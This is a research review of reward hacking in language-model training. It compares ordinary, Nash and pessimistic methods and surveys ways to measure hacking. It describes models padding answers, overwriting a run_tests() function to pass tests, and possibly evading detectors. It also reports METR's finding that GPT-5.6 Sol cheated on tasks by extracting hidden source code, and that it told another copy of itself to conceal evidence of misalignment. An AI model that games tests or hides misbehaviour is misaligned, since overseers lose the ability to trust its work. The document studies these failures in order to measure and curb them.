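Few researchers have trained the same language model with ordinary, Nash and pessimistic methods and then looked for exploits. The most complete experiment is by Gupta and colleagues, who tried all three on two tasks and tracked two common exploits, overlong responses and needless lists. Experiments from 2026 address narrower questions, such as whether self-play needs a KL penalty. The largest policy in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier systems.

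### Early results for Nash training

The first Nash-MD experiments, in 2023, compared 13 trained summarisation policies with each other and with the starting model, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Every trained policy beat the starting model in 94% to 99% of comparisons, so this test barely separated them. Against the policy from ordinary training, their results varied more. The best Nash-MD policy won 60% of those comparisons, self-play won 49%, and the two final Nash-EMA policies won 47% and 32%. The policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%, and it lost to every other trained policy.

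These figures showed that Nash training was workable, which was the experiment's only aim. The Nash methods shared one set of largely untuned settings, and ordinary training used a different learned model, so we can't tell from the 60% which of these differences mattered. None of the figures measures reward hacking. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, so their results don't show whether it reduces reward hacking in language models.

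### Five methods on two tasks

Gupta and colleagues used two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the reward and preference models had 3 billion each. Making the scoring models larger than the policy is a common precaution against reward hacking. The second task was writing the assistant's next turn in dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. For this task, the policy, reward model and preference model were all based on PaLM and had 8 billion parameters each.

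The experiment compared five methods on each task. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, served as ordinary training. The others were DPO, Nash-EMA and the two pessimistic methods, PRPO and P3O.

| Method | Training signal | Pessimistic | KL coefficient for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | No | 1 |
| REINFORCE | Reward model | No | 0.1 |
| Nash-EMA | Preference model | No | 0.01 |
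| PRPO | Reward model | Yes | 0.00001 |
| P3O | Preference model | Yes | 0.00001 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger language model that was not used in training, judged the results. It compared each pair of responses in both orders, which removes any bias towards the first or second position. Gupta and colleagues also used its judgments to choose each method's settings, so the results show every method at the setting this judge rated highest.

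The pessimistic methods got more tuning than the others on summaries and less on helpfulness. For summaries, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were each tuned over seven KL coefficients. The pessimistic methods used a single KL coefficient but were tuned over seven values of $\lambda$ (the penalty on the adversary for departing from the fitted model), two learning rates for the adversary and five values of $\alpha$ (the data policy's share in the rival). For helpfulness, they were tuned over two values each of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, while the other methods were tuned over six KL coefficients. Extra tuning could explain part of the pessimistic methods' lead on summaries, but probably not on helpfulness.

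### What happened to the scores and the responses

In the summarisation runs, REINFORCE clearly hacked its reward model when the KL coefficient was 0.01 or 0.001. Its win rate over the starting model stayed close to 100% according to the reward model it trained on, but fell steadily according to Gemini. A coefficient of 0.1 gave the best result. DPO also got worse with long training, even at its best setting.

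The two pessimistic methods reached higher win rates on summaries than the other three, and their win rates did not fall over 20,000 training steps. Their lead on summaries grew when Gupta and colleagues compared final checkpoints instead of best ones. However, REINFORCE scored higher than either of them on the training signal. A method that hacks its reward should lead on the proxy and trail when an outside judge evaluates it, so this reversal is better evidence of reward hacking than the win rates alone.

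The responses differed in length and format. The table covers the four methods that sample new responses during training, arranged by kind of learned model and by whether the method is pessimistic.

| | Without pessimism | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | REINFORCE: overlong summaries; long helpfulness answers, nearly all of them lists | PRPO: summaries of normal length; shorter answers, lists about as common as in the data |
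| Preference model | Nash-EMA: overlong summaries; long helpfulness answers, more than half of them lists | P3O: summaries of normal length; shorter answers, lists about as common as in the data |

On the helpfulness task, models trained with REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers about 40% to 50% longer than models trained with P3O and PRPO did. All four models wrote longer answers than those in the preference data, so pessimism limited the growth in length but didn't prevent it. On the summarization task, the P3O and PRPO models' summaries ended up at about the average length of the summaries raters had preferred.

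Replacing the reward model with a preference model (down a column) makes little difference to length. Nash-EMA used fewer lists than REINFORCE, but still far more than the data contain. Adding pessimism (across a row) reduces both exploits with either kind of model. These results suggest that pessimism curbed the exploits and that the Nash form did little by itself. The preference model may still have helped in other ways, since P3O beat PRPO in the judge's comparisons.

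### What the two-by-two reading leaves open

In the top row, PRPO adds pessimism, a bounded payoff and a moving opponent, so the comparison can't show which of the three changes reduced the padding.

The bottom row is a cleaner comparison, because Nash-EMA and P3O both use win probabilities and play against a moving average of the policy. They differ in the adversarial preference player and in the KL coefficient. P3O's coefficient was 1,000 times smaller on summaries, which should have worked against it, because a weaker penalty normally allows more hacking. The bottom row is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that pessimism itself matters. Ahmed and colleagues also compare a robust method with a Nash method on the same preference models, but they report win rates and no exploits.

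The choice of settings may have exaggerated the gap on helpfulness. The judge tended to pick long answers on helpfulness, so choosing settings by its verdicts favoured weak KL penalties, of 0.001 or less, for REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. With stronger penalties, both methods might have produced shorter answers with a small loss in win rate. Gupta and colleagues note that both scored well at low KL coefficients despite obvious problems with length and lists. However, the settings for P3O and PRPO were chosen by the same judge's verdicts, and those methods did not produce such long answers.

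It is also unclear how far each policy moved from its starting point. According to the paper's main text, P3O and PRPO moved further than REINFORCE on summaries, but according to the caption to the KL divergence plots, the pessimistic methods had consistently *lower* divergence than the others. These statements can't both be true of the summarisation runs. The contradiction doesn't affect the length results, but the earlier argument that pessimism does more than make a policy cautious depends on the main text being right.

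The confidence intervals cover the sampling of judged responses. They don't cover differences between repeated training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

### How pessimism could have limited length

Pessimism does little about errors on common comparisons, such as those between longer and shorter responses. The penalty on the preference player helps to explain why P3O still limited length.

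Suppose the policy always writes a longer response than its rival, and the fitted model gives the longer one a 60% chance of winning. The preference player wants to lower that figure, but it pays $\lambda$ times the average divergence from the fitted model on pairs from the data. At the chosen value for summaries, $\lambda = 32$, its best move depends on how common such pairs are:

- If every pair in the data is of this kind, it lowers 60% only to about 59%.
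- If one pair in a hundred is of this kind, it lowers 60% to about 17%.

A moderately long summary resembles many examples in the data, so the policy keeps nearly all of the reward for writing one. A summary much longer than usual has few close matches, so the preference player can withdraw the reward with little loss of fit to the data. This would roughly explain why Gupta and colleagues observed policies settling at a length their raters liked.

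The calculation is idealised, since a neural network trained by small steps won't reach its best reply exactly. The rival also changes during training. It is a running average that gives each new set of the policy's parameters a weight of 0.0025, so it reflects the policy over roughly the last 400 steps. The preference player therefore acts mainly on recent changes in the policy's behaviour. A slow drift towards longer text would give it a smaller difference to act on than a sudden shift would.

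### The judge's taste for length

For summaries, the prompt described the judge as an expert who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". This favoured P3O and PRPO, which wrote the shortest summaries. Their higher win rates therefore partly reflect length, which the length counts had already measured.

For helpfulness, the judge's standard prompt asked only which response was more helpful. With this prompt, Nash-EMA did about as well as the pessimistic methods against the reference policy, and P3O and PRPO no longer beat it head to head. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the judge and the preference model used in training both favoring long, list-heavy answers. When they changed the prompt to ask for helpful but not overly verbose responses, Nash-EMA and REINFORCE did much worse, while P3O and PRPO still did well.

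The ranking therefore depends on the judge's instructions. Nash-EMA's strong result under the neutral prompt could mean that its answers were as helpful as the result suggests, or that two learned judges shared a bias. Only human raters, or a judge with a known tolerance for length, could settle this. But a policy is safer to deploy if its ranking holds up under a reasonable change to the judge's instructions, and the pessimistic methods did better on that test.

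Some of the extra length was padding. In one printed dialogue, the user asked about the world's largest lake and then thanked the assistant. P3O replied with a short "You're welcome". REINFORCE went on to praise the Salton Sea at length under bold headings, and Nash-EMA wrote a paragraph about the Caspian Sea.

Other examples are less one-sided. A runner writes that her knees and pelvis have hurt since she returned to running after having a baby. Nash-EMA's 61-word summary mentions the baby, while P3O's 22-word summary omits it, though it matters to anyone giving advice. REINFORCE's summary wrongly states that she has been jogging for the past year and a half, when she had stopped for that long. Because Gupta and colleagues hand-picked these examples, they can't show how often each kind of difference occurs. They do show that a shorter response isn't always a less hacked one, and that counting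 words would miss REINFORCE's error.

### Self-play with a pull towards the reference policy

SPPO and SPO, two of the self-play methods described earlier, have no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested what happens when such a penalty is added to SPPO. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right] + \lambda\,R(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

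The first term is SPPO's loss, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. The second term penalises distance from the reference policy, and $R$ can be any of several distance measures. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in P3O.

Two of the measures are KL divergences. Reverse KL is the usual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises a policy for producing text that the reference policy rarely produces. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, penalises it for rarely producing text that the reference often produces. Tang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the penalty is sufficiently convex and training always uses fresh samples. Forward KL alone doesn't meet the convexity condition, but a mixture with reverse KL can.

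This is Nash training with a stronger anchor to the reference policy and no adversarial preference model. It therefore tests whether staying near that policy helps self-play, not whether pessimism helps.

Tang and colleagues trained three language models on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, divided into three rounds. PairRM, the same small preference model that Ahmed and colleagues used, compared five sampled responses per prompt. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in answer length. The next table shows results after three rounds, with average length in characters.

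| Starting model | SPPO win rate | RSPO win rate | SPPO length | RSPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.4% | 2,163 | 2,286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 43.7% | 2,066 | 2,504 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.5% | 51.8% | 2,471 | 2,443 |

The penalty improved the win rate on all three models, and by a lot on two of them. But RSPO's answers were 6% longer than SPPO's on Mistral and 21% longer on Llama. This is odd because RSPO pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and the original Mistral model's answers averaged only 1,676 characters.

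Forward KL shortened answers but lowered their quality. On Llama, the stronger of two forward KL penalties reduced the average answer to 1,948 characters and the length-controlled win rate to 36.6%, which is below SPPO's. The gain in the table therefore did not come from limiting length.

Tuning may also account for some of RSPO's lead over SPPO. Tang and colleagues chose RSPO's penalty and its strength separately for each starting model, but ran SPPO at its default settings. On Mistral, cutting the forward KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered RSPO's win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. That 3.2-point drop is nearly half of its lead over SPPO.

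### Which of these results concern hacking

The best evidence of over-optimisation comes from a longer run of SPPO without the penalty, in which Tang and colleagues extended their replication on Mistral to nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

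From round 3 to round 9, answers grew by two-thirds while the length-controlled win rate fell by almost five points. The raw win rate hardly changed, which suggests that the benchmark's judge missed a loss of quality because the answers were longer. Self-play didn't stop the policy from padding its answers. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that over-optimisation caused the decline. To confirm this, they would need to show that PairRM's scores kept rising over the same rounds. They also report that reverse KL reduced the decline over the first five rounds, which is the most relevant result for RSPO as a defence against reward hacking.

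The large gains after three rounds are mostly evidence of better benchmark performance. PairRM, which supplied the training signal, preferred RSPO's round-3 Mistral policy to SPPO's 57% of the time. If SPPO had exploited PairRM more than RSPO did, PairRM should have favoured SPPO. RSPO did better on both the training signal and the benchmark, which looks like more successful training.

The 57% win rate also means that SPPO was well short of the Nash equilibrium it was designed to find. Its duality gap was at least 0.07 if the reported rate is treated as a win probability. The reference penalty may have helped partly by making training steadier.

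RSPO also did better on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and its responses to the same prompt were more varied. ArmoRM, an outside reward model, gave RSPO an overall score of 0.719 and SPPO 0.716, a much smaller difference than on AlpacaEval. None of these evaluations tested for a particular exploit.

#### A stronger preference model

If the penalty works by limiting the damage from PairRM's mistakes, it should matter less with a more accurate preference model. Tang and colleagues trained Llama with GPM-8B, a stronger preference model with about 20 times as many parameters as PairRM. They report an improvement of only 0.44 points, apparently RSPO's lead over SPPO, compared with a lead of 4.9 points with PairRM. SPPO with GPM-8B also did about as well as RSPO with PairRM.

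This fits the explanation that the penalty compensates for a weak preference model, and suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit by improving the preference model instead. However, this is one comparison on one starting model, and settings that work well with PairRM may not suit GPM-8B.

#### The synthetic example

Tang and colleagues also illustrate over-optimisation with a small mathematical game. One player chooses a number $y$ to maximise, and the other a number $y'$ to minimise,

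$$f(y,y') = \frac{\alpha}{2}y'^2 + (y'-1)(y-1) - \frac{\alpha}{2}y^2.$$

The true game has $\alpha = 2$, but the learner trains on a faulty version with $\alpha = 1$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the true equilibrium at $y=-0.2$, $y'=0.6$ and the faulty one at $y=0$, $y'=1$. Self-play without a penalty moves towards the faulty equilibrium. A penalty of the right strength stops it near the true one.

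The outcome depends on where the reference point is. Tang and colleagues place the true equilibrium between the reference point and the faulty equilibrium, so a pull towards the reference point corrects the error. If both were on the same side of the true equilibrium, no point between them would be correct. The example shows how a penalty can help when the reference policy errs in the opposite direction from the preference model, but it isn't evidence that language models meet this condition.

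### A claim that pessimism makes hacking worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking when the policy later trains online, on its own fresh responses. This appears to contradict the case for pessimistic training. They trained three policies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using DPO on UltraFeedback with KL coefficients of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each policy then trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to maximise the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The true reward was accuracy on the final answers, which was kept out of training.

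The paper's measure of hacking damage rose with the coefficient, from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8. The paper concludes that developers should calibrate conservatism rather than maximise it.

#### Whether this is minimax pessimism

The conservatism in this experiment comes from DPO's KL coefficient. A higher coefficient keeps the policy close to the reference regardless of where the reward is uncertain. Neither stage of training has an opponent that chooses an unfavourable reward model, so this conservatism has little to do with minimax pessimism.

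The later stage isn't pessimistic either, because it maximises the average of the three reward models. Suppose the models score one response 5, 5 and $-1$, and another 2, 2 and 2. The responses average 3 and 2, so training favours the first, even though the models disagree about it. A pessimistic method that used the lowest score would favour the second, because 2 is higher than $-1$. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding of Gupta and colleagues that an adversarial reward or preference model reduced padding. At most, it suggests that a strong KL penalty early in training may not protect a policy later.

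#### Problems with the result

The evidence for even this narrower claim is weak. The KL penalty in the online stage also grows with the DPO coefficient, so the three runs differ in both stages, and a difference in outcomes can't be attributed to offline training alone.

The measure of damage is a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues define the gap at step $t$ as

$$G(t) = \frac{\hat r(t)}{|\hat r(0)|+\epsilon} - \frac{a(t)}{|a(0)|+\epsilon},$$

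where $\hat r$ is the average proxy reward, $a$ is accuracy and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then add up the gap over training, counting only the steps where it is positive. This causes trouble in three ways:

- Reward models fitted to comparisons have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every score leaves training unchanged but changes the gap.
- If the proxy reward starts below zero, the first term starts at $-1$ and the gap starts near $-2$, so a real increase in the proxy may not count at all.
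- If accuracy on the first evaluation is zero, any later success divides by $\epsilon$ and makes the gap enormous and negative.

The last of these may have happened in the run with the lowest coefficient, where the gap reached about $-3$ million. With the standard value of $\epsilon$ for 32-bit numbers, an accuracy that rose from zero to about 36% would give that figure. Such a run would look almost free of hacking because of how the formula treats a starting accuracy of zero.

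The gap was also negative for most of training in all three runs. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean that the proxy overestimated true performance, but under their definition a negative gap means that the proxy had risen less from its starting value than accuracy had.

Three settings are too few to establish a trend. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with $p < 0.05$, but three values can occur in only six orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect increasing order one time in six. They acknowledge that their fitted curve passes exactly through the three points by construction, and that one model family isn't enough to generalise from.

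The proposed mechanism also conflicts with the paper's own measurements. The paper argues that a high KL coefficient makes responses less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data, where errors are easier to exploit. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their word choices are, at 0.81 to 0.82, and responses from the most conservative policy were closer to the reward models' training data. The proof in the paper's appendix also concludes that entropy rises with the coefficient, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

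One finding fits their account better. The three reward models' scores differed more on responses from the more conservative policies, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 at the highest coefficient and 1.80 at the lowest. If repeated runs show the same pattern, closeness to familiar data would be a poor guide to a reward model's reliability. That would be a reason to use methods that respond directly to these differences, as pessimistic training does.

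## How to measure whether a policy exploited its reward

The language-model experiments relied mostly on win rates from judges and on word counts, and neither is enough to establish whether a policy exploited its reward. Researchers can measure reward hacking only when they have a stand-in for the true reward, which may be a stronger reward model, a planted flaw, a set of protected tests, an exactly solved game or an outside judge. The choice of stand-in determines which kinds of hacking an experiment can detect.

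### A hidden gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They did not use the gold model to optimise the policies, but they could easily score any response with it. Measuring the same effects with human raters would have required a very large number of labels.

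As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described this with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $R$ is the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

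The formulas also show how far a policy can move past its peak and still beat the initial model. Best-of-$N$ peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Beating the initial model therefore doesn't show that training stopped before over-optimisation began.

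Later work changed the gold reward and the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and varied the number of labelled pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range.

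Their theory puts an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit. A KL budget that suits a large preference dataset may therefore be too large for a small one.

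The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than it looks, because $\log M$ fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. It explained 99.0% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. The theory also doesn't account for the fall in gold reward after the peak. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the true reward on average. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train any policies.

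A gold reward also comes from a model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. If the gold model and the reward model used in training both overrate padding, the gold model will score a padded summary as a real improvement.

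Gold rewards are also a poor test of Nash training. Preferences that follow a gold score contain no cycles, and Nash training differs most from ordinary training when there are cycles. A fairer test would use a gold *preference* model that pools several groups of simulated raters, as Ahmed and colleagues did with film reviews.

### Flaws planted on purpose

Experimenters can also add an error to the reward themselves. They start with a reward $r$ that they are willing to treat as true, and train on

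$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ contains the trigger}\,].$$

The last factor is 1 if the response contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger could be a fixed closing phrase, so that a text search finds every response that uses it.

This design suits pessimistic training because the protection such training gives depends on how strong an error is and how common it is in the data, and the experimenter can set both. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $b = 0.4$ turns an even match into a 60% win for the response with the trigger, and $b = 3$ turns it into a 95% win. The experimenter can then vary how often the trigger appears in the preference data to find when the ambiguity set stops including a model without the flaw.

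The policy also has to be able to find the flaw. A run with 200 steps of 256 responses samples 51,200 responses. If the reference policy writes the trigger once in a million responses and training doesn't change that rate, the trigger has about a 5% chance of appearing during the run, and if it doesn't appear, every method will seem robust.

A planted trigger, such as a meaningless phrase that raises the reward, can show that a method resists one type of error. A policy that avoids the phrase may still be exploiting another weakness, which a text search for the phrase would miss. Natural errors, such as a reward for extra length, are harder to separate from quality because extra length sometimes adds useful detail.

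### Coding tasks with tests the model can overwrite

Programming allows a more realistic planted flaw. In one openly available coding environment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solves medium and hard LeetCode problems, and the function `run_tests()` checks its code. The prompt includes the function's name, but not the fact that any function of the same name in the model's answer will replace the original. The model can therefore earn full reward by writing its own `run_tests()` that always passes.

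A response counts as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the test function but fails the full set of real tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of evaluation responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test. The evaluation used different names for the function, so the model had learned more than just a particular name to write.

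The experimenters also trained a model without the loophole. This control shows how much skill the model could have gained without hacking, so a method that merely stops the model from learning won't look successful. They then tried detectors that flagged suspected hacks. When a flag led to a penalty, a perfect detector kept the hack rate near zero. With a 90% accurate detector, the model learned the hack in one of three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%.

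A fairly accurate detector can fail if the penalty is too small. A passing response earned 3.5 points, an incorrect one in the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty for a detected hack was 3. If the detector catches nine hacks in ten, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, still more than an incorrect response. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points for a hack to earn less.

The real tests in this test bed are a much better stand-in for the true reward than another learned model would be, because the policy can't access them. The test bed also covers tampering, which summarisation experiments can't. But it involves only one small model and one kind of loophole, and even the real tests can miss faults in code. The countermeasures tested were penalties, discarding flagged responses and changing the training prompt, so the results aren't direct evidence about Nash or pessimistic training.

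### Exact games and outside judges

In a game with only a few responses, experimenters can write down the true preferences and compute the equilibrium, the best rival and the worst plausible preference model. They can then tell whether a failure comes from the objective or from the algorithm that approximates it. Gupta and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues used small games for this purpose. Such games can't show which errors a neural preference model will make, or whether a language model will find responses that exploit those errors.

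Most published comparisons use outside judges because they can assess ordinary text on almost any task. These judges can show which policy's responses they prefer. To show that the losing policy hacked its reward, researchers also need the training signal's scores on the same responses.

### The gap between proxy and gold reward

The most direct measure of reward hacking is how much of a policy's gain on the proxy is missing from its gold reward:

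$$G(\pi) = \bigl[\hat r(\pi) - \hat r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr] - \bigl[r(\pi) - r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr].$$

Here $\hat r(\pi)$ and $r(\pi)$ are the policy's average proxy and gold rewards. The subtraction makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy scored zero, gave the gold scores a variance of one, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preference probabilities.

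For Nash training, the natural version uses win probabilities against a fixed opponent:

$$G_P(\pi) = \hat P(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - P(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned preference model and $P$ the gold one. In pessimistic training the preference model changes along with the policy, so the experimenter should score every method with the same frozen copy of the original. The opponent also matters. If two policies each beat the reference policy 99% of the time under both models, the gap is zero for both, even if one is much better than the other. A stronger opponent would reveal the difference.

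A positive gap doesn't always mean that quality has fallen. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that selecting responses with high proxy scores then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

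If the variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1. This gap of 1 grows with more optimisation, but the responses keep improving. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall in gold reward mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data.

A gap of zero can be equally misleading, because a policy that never changes has no gap. Researchers should therefore report the gold gain alongside the gap.

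### KL distance is not a measure of hacking

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence holds constant how far each has moved from the reference policy, but the policies can still differ greatly in how much they hack. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A policy that opens every answer with "Sure" and is otherwise identical has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. A policy that raises a hack from 1% to 10% of its responses, without changing the relative frequencies of the others, has a divergence of only 0.14 nats.

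Training algorithms also use different amounts of KL for the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$N$ both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. A comparison of ordinary, Nash and pessimistic training could use the same plot, with one frozen proxy for all three.

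KL is more useful for comparing policies trained with the same algorithm. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At the same distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but the same gold scores, so the gap between the two was larger. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

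### Hack rates and what detectors miss

The hack rate is the number of responses that use a known exploit divided by the number checked. It depends on which responses count as hacks. In the coding test bed, the rate was 79% for successful hacks alone and about 93% when it included correct solutions that also overwrote the test. The broader rate can give an earlier warning. When the experimenters discarded successful hacks from training, attempts to overwrite the test still became more common, and the final hack rate was 0.9% even with a perfect detector.

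For exploits that no simple rule can find, a detector's own errors affect the result. If $h$ is the true hack rate, the share of responses that the detector flags is

$$h \times \text{recall} + (1-h)\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

Recall is the share of hacks that the detector catches. Suppose a detector with no false positives catches 90% of hacks early in training, when 20% of responses are hacks. If the policy then learns to write hacks that are harder to recognise, recall may fall to 45% while the true hack rate doubles to 40%, and the detector would still flag 18% of responses.

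The coding experiments suggest that this can happen. In the few runs where the model learned to hack despite an imperfect detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of them, responses grew unusually long, and the detector, a language model, was less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to establish that the policy had learned to evade detection. Researchers should still measure recall again on the final policy's responses by checking a random sample of *unflagged* responses with another method.

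A high proxy score is not a reliable flag either. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compared detectors on synthetic over-optimisation, overlong answers and needless refusals. Thresholds on the proxy score had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.79. Their own detector reached 0.86 to 0.91. It compares the trained policy's responses with those of the original model, infers a reward that would explain the change, and splits this reward into many features. It then flags a feature if

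$$\frac{\text{average contribution on known hacks} - \text{usual contribution}}{\text{usual standard deviation}} > 2$$

and the feature raises the reward on those hacks.

The method doesn't need access to the original reward model, so it could help compare policies trained by different methods. It assumes the trained policy has the exponential form given earlier for ordinary training. A Nash policy at the equilibrium of the penalised game also has this form. However, the detector needs examples of known hacks, so a low rate of detected hacks would not rule out an unfamiliar exploit.

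Sampling also limits what a measured rate of zero can show. If none of 300 randomly chosen responses is a hack, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. If the detector misses half of all hacks, that upper limit doubles to 2%.

### How the scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

Evaluators who detect a hack still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

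| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

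Discarding the cheating attempts changes which tasks are scored. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those tasks are discarded. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, discarding them removes likely failures and inflates its success rate. In METR's evaluation, discarding cheating attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Experiments on reward hacking should therefore fix the scoring rule in advance and also report the result under the alternatives.

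METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become *more* concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

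### Drift in length and format

Average length, the share of responses that contain lists and the frequency of stock phrases are easy to measure without a gold reward. The responses that people preferred in the original data are a natural baseline.

Average length can stay the same even when a policy's answers change. If half of its 100-word answers shrink to 50 words and the rest grow to 150, the average is still 100. Researchers should look at the whole distribution of lengths and check whether the extra words improve the gold reward.

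Controlling length doesn't necessarily stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The policy can exploit other features once length is no longer rewarded.

### Steps until true quality falls

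Bukharin and colleagues describe the time until reward hacking appears as the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness before their attack. With a gold reward, it is the training step $t^*$ at which the gold reward peaks. The size of the later fall is

$$r(\pi_{t^*}) - r(\pi_T),$$

where $T$ is the final step.

Gold reward can peak later for reasons other than robustness. Halving the learning rate may roughly double the number of steps before the peak, and pessimistic methods may learn more slowly because the opponent keeps lowering the reward. A strong KL penalty can prevent any fall in gold reward by stopping the policy before it reaches the peak. A useful report therefore includes the height of the peak and the gold reward at the last checkpoint as well as the number of steps.

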